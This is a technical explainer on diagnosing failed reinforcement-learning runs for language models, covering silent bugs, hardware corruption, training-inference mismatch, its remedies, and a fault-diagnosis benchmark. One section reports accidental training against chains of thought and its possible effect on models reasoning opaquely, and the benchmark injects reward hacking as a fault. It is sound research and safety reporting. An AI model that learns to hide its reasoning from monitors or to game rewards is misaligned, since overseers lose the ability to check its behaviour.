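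### How much a success should change the team's mind

Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. The odds that the cause is infrastructure, after a remedy has worked, are

$$\frac{P(\text{infra} \mid \text{works})}{P(\text{alg} \mid \text{works})} = \frac{P(\text{infra})}{P(\text{alg})}\times\frac{P(\text{works} \mid \text{infra})}{P(\text{works} \mid \text{alg})}$$

In an example with invented numbers, a team initially thinks infrastructure and algorithmic causes are equally likely. It tries a broad remedy, such as a lower learning rate with tighter clipping, that works in 80% of infrastructure cases and 60% of algorithmic ones. It then considers keeping the algorithm fixed and replacing the rollout engine with one that reproduces the trainer's probabilities, which works in 95% of infrastructure cases and 5% of algorithmic ones.

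| Change | Infrastructure : algorithm if it works | Infrastructure : algorithm if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Broad remedy | 57:43 | 33:67 |
| Engine swap | 95:5 | 5:95 |

If the team doesn't know the cause, the broad remedy is more likely to save the run, since it works 70% of the time overall and the engine swap works only 50%. But the team learns almost nothing about the cause when the broad remedy works. It would take about ten independent successes of that kind to provide as much evidence as one successful engine swap, and the remedies teams usually try are not independent, because most of them work by making updates smaller.

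Even a successful swap is weaker evidence when luck affects whether a run collapses. If 30% of runs would have survived with no change, one successful swap gives odds of 74:26 in favor of an infrastructure cause, instead of 95:5. Repeating both versions with several seeds recovers some of the lost certainty. The conclusion also depends on the starting odds. If nine in ten of a team's past failures were algorithmic, the team should put the probability of an infrastructure cause at about 68% after a successful swap, ignoring luck, and at 13% after a successful broad remedy.

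The calculation also assumes exactly one cause. In the rounding example, an engine swap would cut the collapse rate from 70% to 5%, and the team would conclude with some confidence that the infrastructure caused the collapses. They would not learn that a lower learning rate would have worked equally well.

### Loud and silent faults

Engineers rarely mistake a fault for a weak algorithm when it stops the run or prints an error. A silent fault changes the results while the program keeps running. Yu and colleagues describe a missing attribute in DeepSpeed's gradient accumulation code that crashed OpenRLHF during training, which one developer called "a serious bug". The DeepSpeed error that kept most of a batch's gradients from reaching the optimiser was also in gradient accumulation, but it caused no crash and distorted published comparisons.

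A bug in Colossal-AI let one process clear gradients that other processes were still using, which could either crash the run or silently produce wrong results. Another Colossal-AI bug made the data loader serve the same prompts repeatedly while the program ran normally. In an RLHF run, the reward on those prompts would probably rise while held-out scores stalled, and an engineer could easily diagnose overfitting and miss the data loader bug.

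Even a warning can suggest the wrong cause. A DeepSpeed user saw messages about loss scaling, a technique that keeps small FP16 gradients from rounding to zero, although the feature was off. The user suspected the code that printed the warnings, but the fault was in communication between devices, which handled FP16 data as BF16 and produced infinite gradients.

Yu and colleagues counted only bugs that someone had reported, labelled and fixed, so their sample leaves out silent faults that nobody noticed. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries*, built a tool that takes patterns from old bug reports and uses a language model to write tests for similar functions. In PyTorch it found 31 silent bugs and 25 crashes that were previously unknown, and 74% of the silent bugs were more than three years old. The usual automatic check, which compares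 results from a CPU and a GPU, would have missed 96% of the silent bugs, presumably because the same wrong logic runs on both. The tool was designed to find silent bugs, so these counts don't show how common silent bugs are compared with crashes, and many of the functions with bugs may never affect an RLHF run.

Silent bugs are hard to test for because, while a crash is always wrong, detecting a wrong number requires the right answer for that function and input. Zhang and colleagues sort silent bugs into nine types and find that eight have no test that works across functions.

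### When the hardware is wrong

Chips sometimes return a wrong result without reporting an error, a problem called silent data corruption. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) studied this on machines with known defects, pairing each with a healthy machine to isolate the effect at different levels of the computation. Someone watching only the training loss could miss the corruption. In some fine-tuning experiments, it caused sudden spikes in the loss, and in the extreme case it ruined the model. The effects varied across defective machines.

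The pretraining experiments showed no spikes, but the measurement may have prevented them. Recording intermediate results kept the chips less busy, which changed how often they made errors. Anthropic's compiler bug also appeared or disappeared depending on whether debugging tools were enabled. A fault that disappears when an engineer turns on detailed logging may therefore still be real. The evidence is limited because defective machines are rare and each experiment used tensor parallelism on a single machine.

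*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd and Wiesner, 2026) reports a controlled study of intermittent corruption during pretraining of LLaMA models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Some corruption behaved like harmless numerical noise, while other corruption produced undefined values that spread through the computation, short spikes in the loss and gradient norm, or lasting changes in the weights. An excessive learning rate or a bad batch of data can also cause a spike in the gradient norm.

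The standard remedy for such spikes is gradient clipping, which shrinks any gradient whose norm exceeds a limit. With a limit of 1, clipping turns a corrupted gradient of norm 1,000 into an update of ordinary size in a meaningless direction. The run usually recovers from one such update, and the defective chip stays in service. Altenbernd and Wiesner instead detect suspicious updates and recompute the latest step, which effectively limited the damage in their experiments. Recomputing also reveals more about the cause than clipping does, because an intermittent hardware error will probably not recur, while a bad batch or an excessive learning rate will produce the same spike again from the same weights and data. A permanently defective chip could also repeat its error, so recomputing the step on different hardware gives better evidence.

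Neither study covers reinforcement learning, where a defective chip in the rollout engine could also do damage by changing the text that the policy learns from. The trainer would then compute correct gradients from the altered text.

### Rewards that see the wrong information

Some silent faults leave every curve looking normal because they change only what the reward code can read. Reasoning models write a chain of thought (CoT) before they answer, and developers read it for signs of bad behaviour. If the reward also depends on the CoT, the policy can get a higher reward by making its reasoning look better, which makes the CoT weaker evidence of what the model is doing.

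Anthropic reported in its 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview that a technical error in some training environments let the reward code see the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The affected episodes involved operating graphical interfaces, office work and a small set of science and engineering problems. In some cases, the reward code included preference models. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic doesn't know whether it significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but considers it plausible that the error had some effect on the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets.

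OpenAI has reported accidentally grading chains of thought in some runs behind released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear loss in how well the reasoning can be monitored but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, an earlier, separate error at Anthropic exposed a much smaller number of Opus 4.6's chains of thought to grading. Redwood argues that Anthropic should have changed its development process after that error.

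By the definitions, these are implementation errors, because the code computed a reward that the developers had not intended. The optimiser then worked correctly, so there may have been no collapse for a remedy to suppress. A direct test is to replace the chain of thought in a saved rollout with unrelated text, leave the answer and any actions unchanged, and score it again. If the reward changes by more than the grader's usual variation, the reward code has access to the reasoning.

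## When the sampling and training engines disagree

Training-inference mismatch occurs when the rollout engine and the trainer give the same token different probabilities despite using the same weights. It is the best-studied infrastructure fault that can look like an unstable algorithm. Policy-gradient methods assume that the trainer's version of the model generated the responses, and the mismatch makes that assumption slightly false. Nearly all the evidence comes from maths problems and number puzzles with verifiable rewards. RLHF also uses a rollout engine and a trainer, so it has the same mismatch, but the studies below don't test how the mismatch interacts with a learned reward.

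### Where the difference comes from

Because of rounding, a total depends on the order of the additions. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) gives an example in a 4-bit format that has no value between 2 and 3. Adding 0.5 and 0.5 gives 1, and adding 2 to that gives 3. Adding 0.5 to 2 first gives 2.5, which rounds to 2, and adding the other 0.5 gives 2 again. Rounding in BF16 is much finer, but a large model performs billions of additions for each token.

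The two programs add numbers in different orders for several reasons. They use different kernels, the GPU programs that carry out single operations such as a matrix multiplication. The rollout engine generates one token at a time, while the trainer processes every position of a finished response at once. Many kernels also divide up a sum according to the batch size, so a prompt can get slightly different probabilities depending on what else is in the batch. Some kernels let parallel threads add to a running total in whatever order they finish, so even identical inputs can give different outputs.

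The number format can matter more than the order. Some teams run the rollout engine in FP8 to generate text faster and keep the trainer in BF16, so the rollout engine uses a less precise copy of the weights.

The sampling and training engines can disagree noticeably even when both use BF16. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* gives an example from Qwen3-8B, which began a solution with "The problem states that there exist real numbers". The two engines nearly agreed on most of these tokens. But after "states", where the sampling engine produced "that", the training engine gave a 56% probability to a colon with a line break.

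### How small errors add up

For a sampled token $y_t$, the mismatch is the trainer's log-probability minus the rollout engine's, with the same weights in both:

$$\delta_t = \log \pi^{\text{train}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi^{\text{rollout}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, so the differences add up in the exponent:

$$\frac{\pi^{\text{train}}(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{rollout}}(y \mid x)} = \exp\left(\sum_{t=1}^{T}\delta_t\right)$$

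If $\delta$ is 0.001 on each of 8,000 tokens, the sum is 8 and the ratio is $e^8$, or 2,981. If the errors are instead independent, with a standard deviation of 0.01, the sum has a standard deviation of $0.01\sqrt{8000} = 0.89$, and the ratio typically changes by a factor of about 2.4. Independent errors therefore distort the ratio far less than small errors that all have the same sign, even when the independent errors are ten times as large.

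A difference of +0.001 on every token cannot hold for all responses, because each engine's probabilities add up to 1. The average of $\delta$ over the rollout engine's samples is $-\mathrm{KL}(\text{rollout} \,\|\, \text{trainer})$, which is never positive. A persistent offset therefore means that, on average, the trainer gives the sampled text less probability than the rollout engine did.

Averages can also hide large errors on single tokens. In one run in *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch*, the mean size of $\delta$ was small, but the largest value in a batch could reach about 1, so one program's probability was about 2.7 times the other's.

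### An engine with no mismatch

VeXact is a rollout engine built to test whether mismatch can make a run collapse. Its token log-probabilities match those of the FSDP trainer bit for bit. It runs the same model code and kernels as the trainer, and the kernels are batch-invariant, meaning they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. VeXact also turns off a shortcut that splits attention over a long text into separately computed pieces. It generates more slowly than an engine that can use the fastest kernel for each batch.

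The first experiments used REINFORCE, which takes one gradient step on each batch and has no clipping that could hide the effect. The larger experiment trained the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B on maths problems with responses of up to 20,480 tokens. With vLLM as the rollout engine, training improved until about step 280, after which the training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 and the reward on AIME 2024, a maths competition, from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, both kept rising, and the training reward reached 0.753 and the AIME reward 0.534. A dense model with 1.7 billion parameters was also much more stable with VeXact.

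GRPO takes several gradient steps on each batch and needs the old policy's probability as the denominator of its ratio. The trainer can recompute this probability, or the rollout engine can supply the one it used when sampling. The study compared both options with VeXact, using the small model and the sanity-test set that Qi and colleagues built.

| Run | Training reward |
|---|---|
| VeXact | Stays near 0.93 |
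| vLLM, recomputed probabilities | Falls from 0.87 to 0.40 in 650 steps, partly recovers, then collapses to near zero after about step 1,665 |
| vLLM, passed-through probabilities | Falls to about 0.4 without collapsing to zero |

In the recomputed run, the estimated KL divergence between the current and old policies stayed almost flat for the first 700 steps, close to its level with VeXact, while the reward was already falling. Both probabilities in the estimate came from the trainer, so it did not include the gap between the trainer and the rollout engine. In the passed-through run, the denominator came from the rollout engine, and the same estimate rose noticeably. A team that recomputes probabilities therefore needs to log $\delta$ directly.

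Recomputing also changed the loss. For an unclipped token, the ratio contributes $-(\rho_t - 1)A_t$ to the loss, where $\rho_t$ is the probability ratio and $A_t$ is the advantage. The researchers calculated this term for the same tokens with each denominator. It stayed near zero with the rollout engine's denominator. With the trainer's, it differed between tokens with positive and negative advantage, and shifted more for the negative ones. So the mismatch was pushing the updates in a consistent direction before it showed up in any KL estimate.

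Passing the sampling engine's probabilities to the trainer corrects the denominator but not the gradient, which is still computed from the trainer's version of the policy. An update can therefore improve that version without improving the sampling engine's version, which generates the responses. To check for this, the researchers updated the model and then recalculated the log-probabilities of the tokens it had just been trained on. Over the first 10 steps of training on GSM8K, the probabilities of 17.3% of tokens moved against their advantage, for example by falling when the advantage was positive, compared with none when using VeXact.

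That last result is surprising, but an update that makes one token more likely can make another less likely even in exact arithmetic, because all tokens share the same weights. The 17.3% also comes from ten steps on one dataset, which can't establish a general rate, so it is weaker evidence than the reward curves.

The GRPO result held with two more random seeds, with a small Llama model and with a second maths dataset. These experiments are strong evidence that mismatch alone can ruin a run, because replacing the rollout engine prevented the collapse without any change to the algorithm. They all used maths datasets, and they don't show how many failed runs in practice have this cause.

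### How a small bias grows

Marek and Ryabinin offer an explanation for why such small differences matter. Suppose a model chooses between the tokens "yes" and "no" and always earns a reward of 1, so it has nothing to learn. The trainer gives "yes" a probability of 0.50, while the rollout engine gives it 0.52. If training adjusts the logit of "yes", the gradient of the log-probability is 0.5 when the engine samples "yes" and −0.5 when it samples "no". The average update is

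$$0.52 \times 0.5 - 0.48 \times 0.5 = 0.02$$

Without mismatch it would be zero. The update makes "yes" slightly more likely, and the system copies the new weights to the rollout engine. If that engine again gives "yes" a little more probability than the trainer does, the next update raises the probability of "yes" again. If the engine had kept its old weights, the increase would have stopped once the trainer's probability for "yes" reached 0.52.

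Marek and Ryabinin call this push drift. At a given point in a response, the average update is

$$\mathbb{E}_q[A\,s] = \mathbb{E}_q[A]\;\mathbb{E}_q[s] + \text{Cov}_q(A, s), \qquad s = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $q$ is the rollout engine's distribution and $A$ is the advantage. The gradient $s$ is known as the score, which has nothing to do with a reward model's score. The first term is the drift, and the second carries the information about which tokens led to better rewards. GRPO's advantages average zero over a group, but this doesn't remove the drift. At a point that usually leads to a correct answer the expected advantage is positive, and after a mistake it is negative.

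To test this, they added a fixed random offset to the rollout engine's weights and trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Training was least stable with rewards of 1 and 0, and most stable with group-centred rewards, which produce less drift. When the rollout engine never received new weights, the order reversed and only rewards of 1 and 0 gave stable training. This fits the explanation, since drift towards a fixed target stops when the trainer reaches it. In further tests on a smaller model, the methods that failed collapsed sooner with larger offsets.

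### Removing the cause

The simplest way to reduce the mismatch is to use FP16 in both engines. Developers moved from FP16 to BF16 because BF16's wider range makes pretraining more robust. Qi and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning needs this range less, since pretraining has already settled the size of the weights and activations. Common frameworks protect small gradients with automatic loss scaling, which multiplies the loss by a large factor and later divides the gradients by the same factor.

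On maths problems, the measured mismatch over whole responses was about 24 times smaller in FP16 than in BF16, where it grew with response length. Training in FP16 reached nearly 100% accuracy on the sanity-test set with no loss of speed. The algorithms tested in FP16, including a plain policy gradient with importance sampling, performed almost identically. This suggests that much of the apparent difference between algorithms in BF16 came from how well they tolerated the mismatch.

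FP16 also helped outside the sanity test. A BF16 run with LoRA collapsed after about 600 steps, and a BF16 run on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model became unstable after about 150. Both stayed stable in FP16. FP16 also did better on a 14-billion-parameter dense model and on Qwen3-30B-A3B. The format hardly changed how well an untrained model answered competition questions, so the gain probably comes from closer agreement between the sampling and training engines. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that FP16's narrow range could cause overflow in extremely large models. FP16 also doesn't help a team that wants the speed of an FP8 rollout engine.

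Raising only the rollout engine's precision can work too. With a BF16 trainer and an FP32 rollout engine, training was fully stable, but generation took nearly three times as long.

Raising the precision of the output layer alone takes less compute, and MiniMax did this for its M1 model in 2025. It can help because rounding in that layer directly affects the token probabilities. Near a logit of 20, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 0.125 apart, so rounding can shift the logit by up to 0.0625 and the token's odds by up to about 6%. In FP32 this error almost disappears. But differences from all the earlier layers remain, and Qi and colleagues report that later work found this change alone did not prevent collapse.

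Batch-invariant kernels, which Thinking Machines described in 2025, are in principle the strongest option because they can remove the mismatch completely, but on their own they only make the rollout engine consistent with itself. VeXact reached exact agreement between the engines by also using the trainer's model code and kernels for rollouts. This takes a lot of engineering and uses the GPUs less efficiently, although VeXact's developers point to newer kernels, including DeepSeek-V4's, that lose less efficiency. A team that trains with a faster engine can still use a slow, exact one as a reference.

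### Routing in mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts models have a source of mismatch that dense models don't. The router picks the experts with the highest scores, so if it picks eight per token, a tiny rounding difference can replace the eighth-ranked expert with the ninth. The token then passes through a different sub-network, and its probability may change by much more than the rounding error.

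*Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) proposes rollout routing replay (R3). The rollout engine records which experts it used for each token, and the trainer uses the same ones. An alternative, R2, replays the experts that the trainer selects with the old weights. R2 keeps the routes fixed while the trainer takes several gradient steps on a batch, but it doesn't remove disagreements between the rollout engine and the trainer.

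*Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested R2 and R3 on Qwen3-30B-A3B with an FP8 rollout engine and a BF16 trainer. Every run used 4,096 maths problems and allowed responses of up to 32,768 tokens. With one gradient step per batch, R3 reduced the mismatch but didn't improve the results. R2 did better than R3 with two steps, but with four or eight, R3 did better and R2 could not keep training stable.

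The likely reason, which Zheng and colleagues propose as a hypothesis, is that replay makes the trainer update a slightly different policy, one that uses experts the current router might not choose. With a single step, an importance-sampling correction was already enough, so replay altered the policy for little benefit. With many steps, the routes would otherwise change a lot within a batch, so holding them fixed became worthwhile.

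Zheng and colleagues' result for one step contradicts the original R3 paper, which reported a gain. They note that the R3 experiments lasted at most 180 steps and used a BF16 rollout engine. These differences may explain the conflict, but neither group ran the other's set-up.

The recorded routes also go out of date as the router learns, and *PR2* (2026) argues that replay is stable only while they remain close to the current ones. It proposes predicting how the router will change and recording the predicted choices instead.

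### Correcting the update

Other remedies leave the mismatch in place and adjust the training update. Importance sampling weights each token by $e^{\delta_t}$, which is the trainer's probability for the token divided by the rollout engine's. In the "yes" and "no" example, the weights are 0.50/0.52 for "yes" and 0.50/0.48 for "no", and the average update becomes zero. Rare tokens can get very large weights, so truncated importance sampling caps the weights, typically at 2 to 5, although capping them brings back some of the drift.

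The best evidence for this correction comes from Zheng and colleagues. When they took one gradient step per batch, a plain policy gradient with truncated weights was the most stable method they tried and gave the best results. Without the weights, entropy dropped sharply and training soon collapsed.

Marek and Ryabinin trained the base version of the same model with an FP8 rollout engine and no correction, and the run stayed stable for 800 steps. The most obvious possible explanation for the conflict is response length, since they limited the prompt and response together to 1,024 tokens, while Zheng and colleagues allowed responses of up to 32,768. The studies also differ in starting model and training data, which could also explain the conflict.

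Token-level weights can be less accurate for longer responses because they correct the probability of the token chosen at each position but not the probability of having reached that position. Zheng and colleagues show that the token-level objective approximates the true one only while the product of the token ratios is close to 1 plus the sum of their deviations from 1. If each ratio is 1.001, the product at 200 tokens is 1.22 and the approximation gives 1.20. At 8,000 tokens, the product is about 2,970 and the approximation gives 9. This may be why the token-level correction delayed collapse in Qi and colleagues' BF16 runs but didn't prevent it.

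Weighting whole responses avoids the approximation but adds noise. In the earlier example, where independent errors add up to a standard deviation of 0.89 over a whole response, the weights vary so much that a batch is only about as informative as 45% of its responses would be with equal weights. This figure, the effective sample size, rises to 99% if FP16 makes each error eight times smaller. That helps explain why such a simple method worked well in FP16.

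Sequence masking limits the noise by dropping any response whose weight exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 3, it would discard about 5% of the responses in this example, but it would always discard a response with a ratio of 2,981. On the sanity-test set, GRPO with sequence masking was the only algorithmic correction that Qi and colleagues found stable in BF16. It learned slowly, and its training accuracy peaked at 95%, compared with 99% for FP16. Its best AIME 2024 score was 34%, compared with 39% for FP16.

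Qi and colleagues attribute the lower scores partly to a deployment gap. Corrections optimise the trainer's version of the policy, but users get the version in the inference software. All the corrections in this part have this weakness. The comparison doesn't isolate its effect, though, because the masked runs also learned more slowly and discarded data.

Combining the two levels worked better in the VeXact experiments. Capping token weights at 2 and rejecting responses with a large total mismatch brought GRPO with vLLM close to the exact engine's reward curve. Rejecting responses based on the gap between the sampling and training engines worked better than rejecting them based on how far the current policy had moved from the one that sampled them. A team without an exact engine could not measure how close the combination comes to it and would have to choose thresholds by trial and error.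 The experiments tested the combination only on the 1.7-billion-parameter model.

GSPO, the GRPO variant in Verma's pipeline, averages the log-ratios over a response:

$$\rho_{\text{seq}} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)$$

GSPO averages over tokens, which makes independent errors almost disappear. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.01 per token, their average over 8,000 tokens has a standard deviation of about 0.0001. A constant error of 0.001 doesn't average out, and GSPO's usual clipping range is only 0.9997 to 1.0004. If the denominator comes from the rollout engine, an offset of +0.001 puts the ratio at 1.001 before the first update, and clipping removes every such response that has a positive advantage. If the trainer recomputes the denominator, the offset cancels out of the first ratio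 and GSPO doesn't correct it.

The evidence on GSPO is mixed. In Qi and colleagues' BF16 runs, it stayed stable for longer than GRPO with truncated token weights, although it did not use the rollout engine's probabilities. In the verl framework, its gradient norm became undefined after 1,200 steps, which stopped further updates. Its designers mainly wanted to handle routing changes in mixture-of-experts models, so it may be unfair to judge it as a remedy for rounding.

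Score centering removes the drift by subtraction. It replaces each score $s$ by

$$\tilde{s} = s - \sum_v q_v\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $q_v$ is the rollout engine's probability for token $v$. In the "yes" and "no" example, this turns the gradients of 0.5 and −0.5 into 0.48 and −0.52, which average zero over the engine's samples. No weight can become extreme, because the subtracted term doesn't depend on which token the engine happened to sample. The sum would need probabilities for about 150,000 tokens at each position, so Marek and Ryabinin store the 128 largest and estimate the rest from the trainer's distribution. Training took within 1% of the usual time in their own software. They haven't measured the extra cost in vLLM or SGLang.

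Score centering's advantage appears when the mismatch is severe. Marek and Ryabinin progressively reduced the precision of the rollout engine, including its cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens. With a 4-bit floating-point cache, uncorrected training of the 30-billion-parameter model collapsed within 200 steps, while score centering reached a training accuracy of 52% and truncated importance sampling 51%. With 8-bit integers for the model and 4-bit integers for the cache, score centering reached 30%, truncated importance sampling 12%, and every other method less than 5%. The score centering result averaged four runs and the truncated importance sampling result three, but most of the other methods had only one run.

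The experiments use a deliberately severe mismatch because milder settings didn't separate the best methods in runs of a practical length. Short runs with severe mismatch serve as a proxy for long runs with mild mismatch. This is reasonable if drift builds up steadily, but it hasn't been tested on long runs.

After centering, a bias remains in the second term of the update, which still averages over the rollout engine's distribution instead of the trainer's. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measured this bias with an FP8 rollout engine. On long responses, the log-probability differences added up to 8.9, a ratio of about 7,300, but the remaining bias was no larger than the ordinary noise in the gradient. A huge ratio for a whole response is therefore a problem for methods that use it as a weight, but it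 doesn't by itself mean that the update points the wrong way.

### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | Speed | Discarded data | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 in both programs | No loss in Qi and colleagues' tests | None | Much smaller rounding differences |
| FP32 rollout engine | Generation nearly three times slower | None | Rounding in the BF16 trainer |
| FP32 output layer | Extra work in one layer | None | Differences from earlier layers |
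| Shared batch-invariant kernels | Slower generation | None | Nothing, if every bit matches |
| Replayed routing | Storage for expert choices | None | Rounding, and a bias from fixed routes |
| Truncated importance sampling | Sometimes an extra trainer pass | None, but it caps large weights | Uncorrected prefixes and some drift |
| Sequence masking | Sometimes an extra trainer pass | Whole responses | Bias from the dropped responses |
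| GSPO | Sometimes an extra trainer pass | Responses outside the clip range | Mismatch, if the trainer recomputes the denominator |
| Score centering | Within 1% of the usual time | None | Averages over the rollout engine's distribution |

The trainer needs the extra pass when it has to recompute the old policy's probabilities, as it does in GRPO with either correction. Qi and colleagues report that this pass takes up about 25% of training. A policy gradient that divides directly by the rollout engine's logged probabilities doesn't need the pass.

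FP16 looks like the best first choice for a model that fits within its range, because it doesn't reduce speed, discards nothing and narrows the deployment gap. A team that needs an FP8 rollout engine must accept some mismatch. In that case, truncated importance sampling has the strongest evidence at large scale and with long responses. Score centering does better in the harshest tests but has been tested less on long responses. The two methods can be combined, which matters most when the rollouts are stale.

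### Mismatch and staleness

Staleness also gives the trainer and the rollout engine different probabilities, but here the weights differ. Zheng and colleagues separate the two by inserting a third probability, the one the trainer computes with the old weights. In logarithms, the gap for each token is

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi^{\text{rollout}}_{\text{old}}} = \underbrace{\log\frac{\pi^{\text{train}}_{\text{old}}}{\pi^{\text{rollout}}_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{mismatch } \delta_t} + \underbrace{\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi^{\text{train}}_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{staleness } \ell_t}$$

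If the rollout engine gave a token a probability of 0.20, the trainer gives it 0.21 with the same weights, and the updated trainer gives it 0.28, then $\delta$ is 0.05 and $\ell$ is 0.29. Most of the gap between 0.20 and 0.28 comes from training, and copying the updated weights to the rollout engine would remove that part.

Mismatch and staleness behave differently over time. Li and colleagues (not the Li cited earlier) trained small Qwen3 models on Countdown for 40 steps. With an FP8 rollout engine, the mismatch stayed near 0.02 per token. With a BF16 engine that kept its initial weights, the staleness grew about a hundredfold. Staleness also compounds, because a biased update moves the trainer further from the old weights, which makes the next update more biased.

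A correction that works for one problem can therefore fail for the other. The table shows test accuracy for the 0.6-billion-parameter model, averaged over three runs. The starting model scored 8.2%, and training without either problem raised accuracy to 46.5%.

| Method | FP8 rollout engine | Stale rollout engine |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| PPO | 26.2% | 0.0% |
| Truncated importance sampling | 43.2% | 20.9% |
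| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both together | 46.0% | 32.0% |

The test had only 64 problems, so the gaps of a few points in the first column could be due to chance. The reversal between score centering and importance sampling is larger, and Marek and Ryabinin found a similar pattern. With an engine that received new weights only every 64 steps, score centering worked best when combined with importance sampling.

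In Marek and Ryabinin's experiments, PPO survived stale rollouts but collapsed with a quantised engine. In Li and colleagues' experiments, it failed completely with stale rollouts. The results for stale rollouts probably differ because the two PPO implementations used different denominators in the ratio. Marek and Ryabinin divided by the probability that the rollout engine had logged, so the ratio grew as the trainer moved away from the old weights, and the clip could limit the change. Li and colleagues divided by the trainer's probability just before each batch. That ratio starts at 1 for every batch, however old the rollouts are, so the clip could not respond to staleness.

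Clipping also mattered in Zheng and colleagues' larger experiments. When they took two or four gradient steps on each batch, training collapsed early if they left out either clipping or routing replay.

Li and colleagues combine the remedies. Their method removes the mismatch by centring, clips the staleness ratio against the rollout engine's weights, and copies new weights to the engine when the effective sample size falls below one half. On a 1.7-billion-parameter model with stale rollouts, it ended at 51.9% accuracy and copied the weights only once in each 40-step run. Training without staleness ended at 57.6%. Importance sampling alone ended at 0.5%, below the starting model's 33.4%.

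Without that one copy, two of the three runs fell below the starting model's accuracy, although the KL divergence from normal training looked healthy. The researchers had measured the divergence on text from the stale engine, but the trainer's errors were on text that this engine rarely wrote. They saw the problem only when they sampled responses from the current policy and compared them with the initial model. These runs were short, with responses of at most 377 tokens, so the one-half threshold may not suit longer ones.

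## How to find the cause of a failed run

A team can study the data recorded during a failed run, or it can change one thing and repeat part of the run. Studying the data takes almost no compute, but different causes can produce the same training curves. Experiments can distinguish between those causes, but they take longer and sometimes require several full runs.

### Diagnosis from the training record

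In *Towards Robust LLM Post-Training*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested how well a program can diagnose a run from its record alone. They built RFT-FaultBench, a collection of 779 short reinforcement learning runs on an arithmetic task. Software injected one of 16 types of fault into 768 of them during training, and the other 11 were normal.

| Family | Injected faults |
|---|---|
| Reward | Inflated rewards, suppressed rewards, reward hacking |
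| Generation | Empty, repetitive, too short or too long responses |
| Optimisation | KL explosion, frozen updates, entropy collapse |
| Credit assignment | Wrong value estimates, unstable advantages, misattributed delayed rewards |
| Tools and environment | Failed tool calls, corrupted observations, episodes that end wrongly |

Each fault has an easy version with obvious effects (320 runs in total across faults) and a hard version with subtler ones (448 runs). The injector can weaken a fault, delay it, increase it gradually or switch it on and off.

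The diagnosis program RFT-FM tracks signals such as reward, KL divergence, entropy, response length and policy loss over 20 training steps. It learns from normal runs how these signals usually behave, measures how far a new run departs from that, and combines the departures into a severity score. If the score exceeds a threshold, RFT-FM flags the run, compares how its signals changed over time with the patterns of known faults, and reports the most likely fault type.

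Precision is the share of flagged runs that are faulty, and recall is the share of faulty runs that the program flags. F1 combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

| Measure | Easy faults | Hard faults |
|---|---|---|
| Detection precision | 99.60% | 99.62% |
| Detection recall | 78.75% | 58.71% |
| Detection F1 | 87.96% | 73.88% |
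| Attribution macro-F1 | 85.51% | 42.16% |

Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for the 16 fault types. Random guessing would score about 6%, so the curves carry information about the fault type, even for hard faults.

The detection scores are much less impressive, because nearly all the runs are faulty. Flagging every run would give an F1 of about 98% on both the easy and the hard faults. The reported precision is consistent with one false alarm among the 11 normal runs, a false-alarm rate of 9%. With so few normal runs, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to 41%. If it were 9% and one run in ten had an easy fault, about half of all alarms would be false.

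The attribution scores also need careful interpretation. After each run, a program checked whether the injected fault had produced its expected signature, and Zhang and colleagues kept only the runs that passed. This filter makes the labels reliable, but it removes faults that left no trace or an unexpected one, which are the hardest to diagnose in practice. The runs were also short, at 20 steps for most easy faults and about 36 on average for hard ones, so the benchmark doesn't include late failures like the collapse after step 280 in the VeXact experiments.

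Many of RFT-FM's labels name symptoms rather than causes. A learning rate set too high can cause a KL explosion, and so can the DeepSpeed bug that made the optimiser ignore its schedule. RFT-FM could label both runs correctly, and the engineer still wouldn't know whether to edit the configuration file or the code. "Frozen updates" could mean a learning rate of zero, gradients that never reach the optimiser, or groups in which every response earns the same reward. The labels in the tool and environment family are closer to causes.

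RFT-FM also tries to repair runs. A language model reads the diagnosis and changes the training configuration, and the run starts again. Zhang and colleagues count a fault as mitigated if the severity score falls by any amount, and it fell in 46.25% of cases. In the median case it rose by 5.84%. Random variation between runs would lower the score about half the time even if the change did nothing, so these results are no evidence that the repairs work overall. The score fell in 73.33% of cases with tool and environment faults, but the changes may only have hidden those faults.

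Records are still useful for deciding what to check first. Verma gives a list for this purpose, which includes these entries:

| Signal | First check |
|---|---|
| Reward of zero | Variation within groups, answer extraction, format reward |
| Reward rises while the held-out score falls | Each component of the reward, the model's behaviour |
| Entropy collapses, then explodes | Spread of rewards, response length |
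| Success rate is flat but rewards are not zero | Whether the model can do the task at all |
| Probability ratios spike in an MoE model | Largest ratio, load on each expert |
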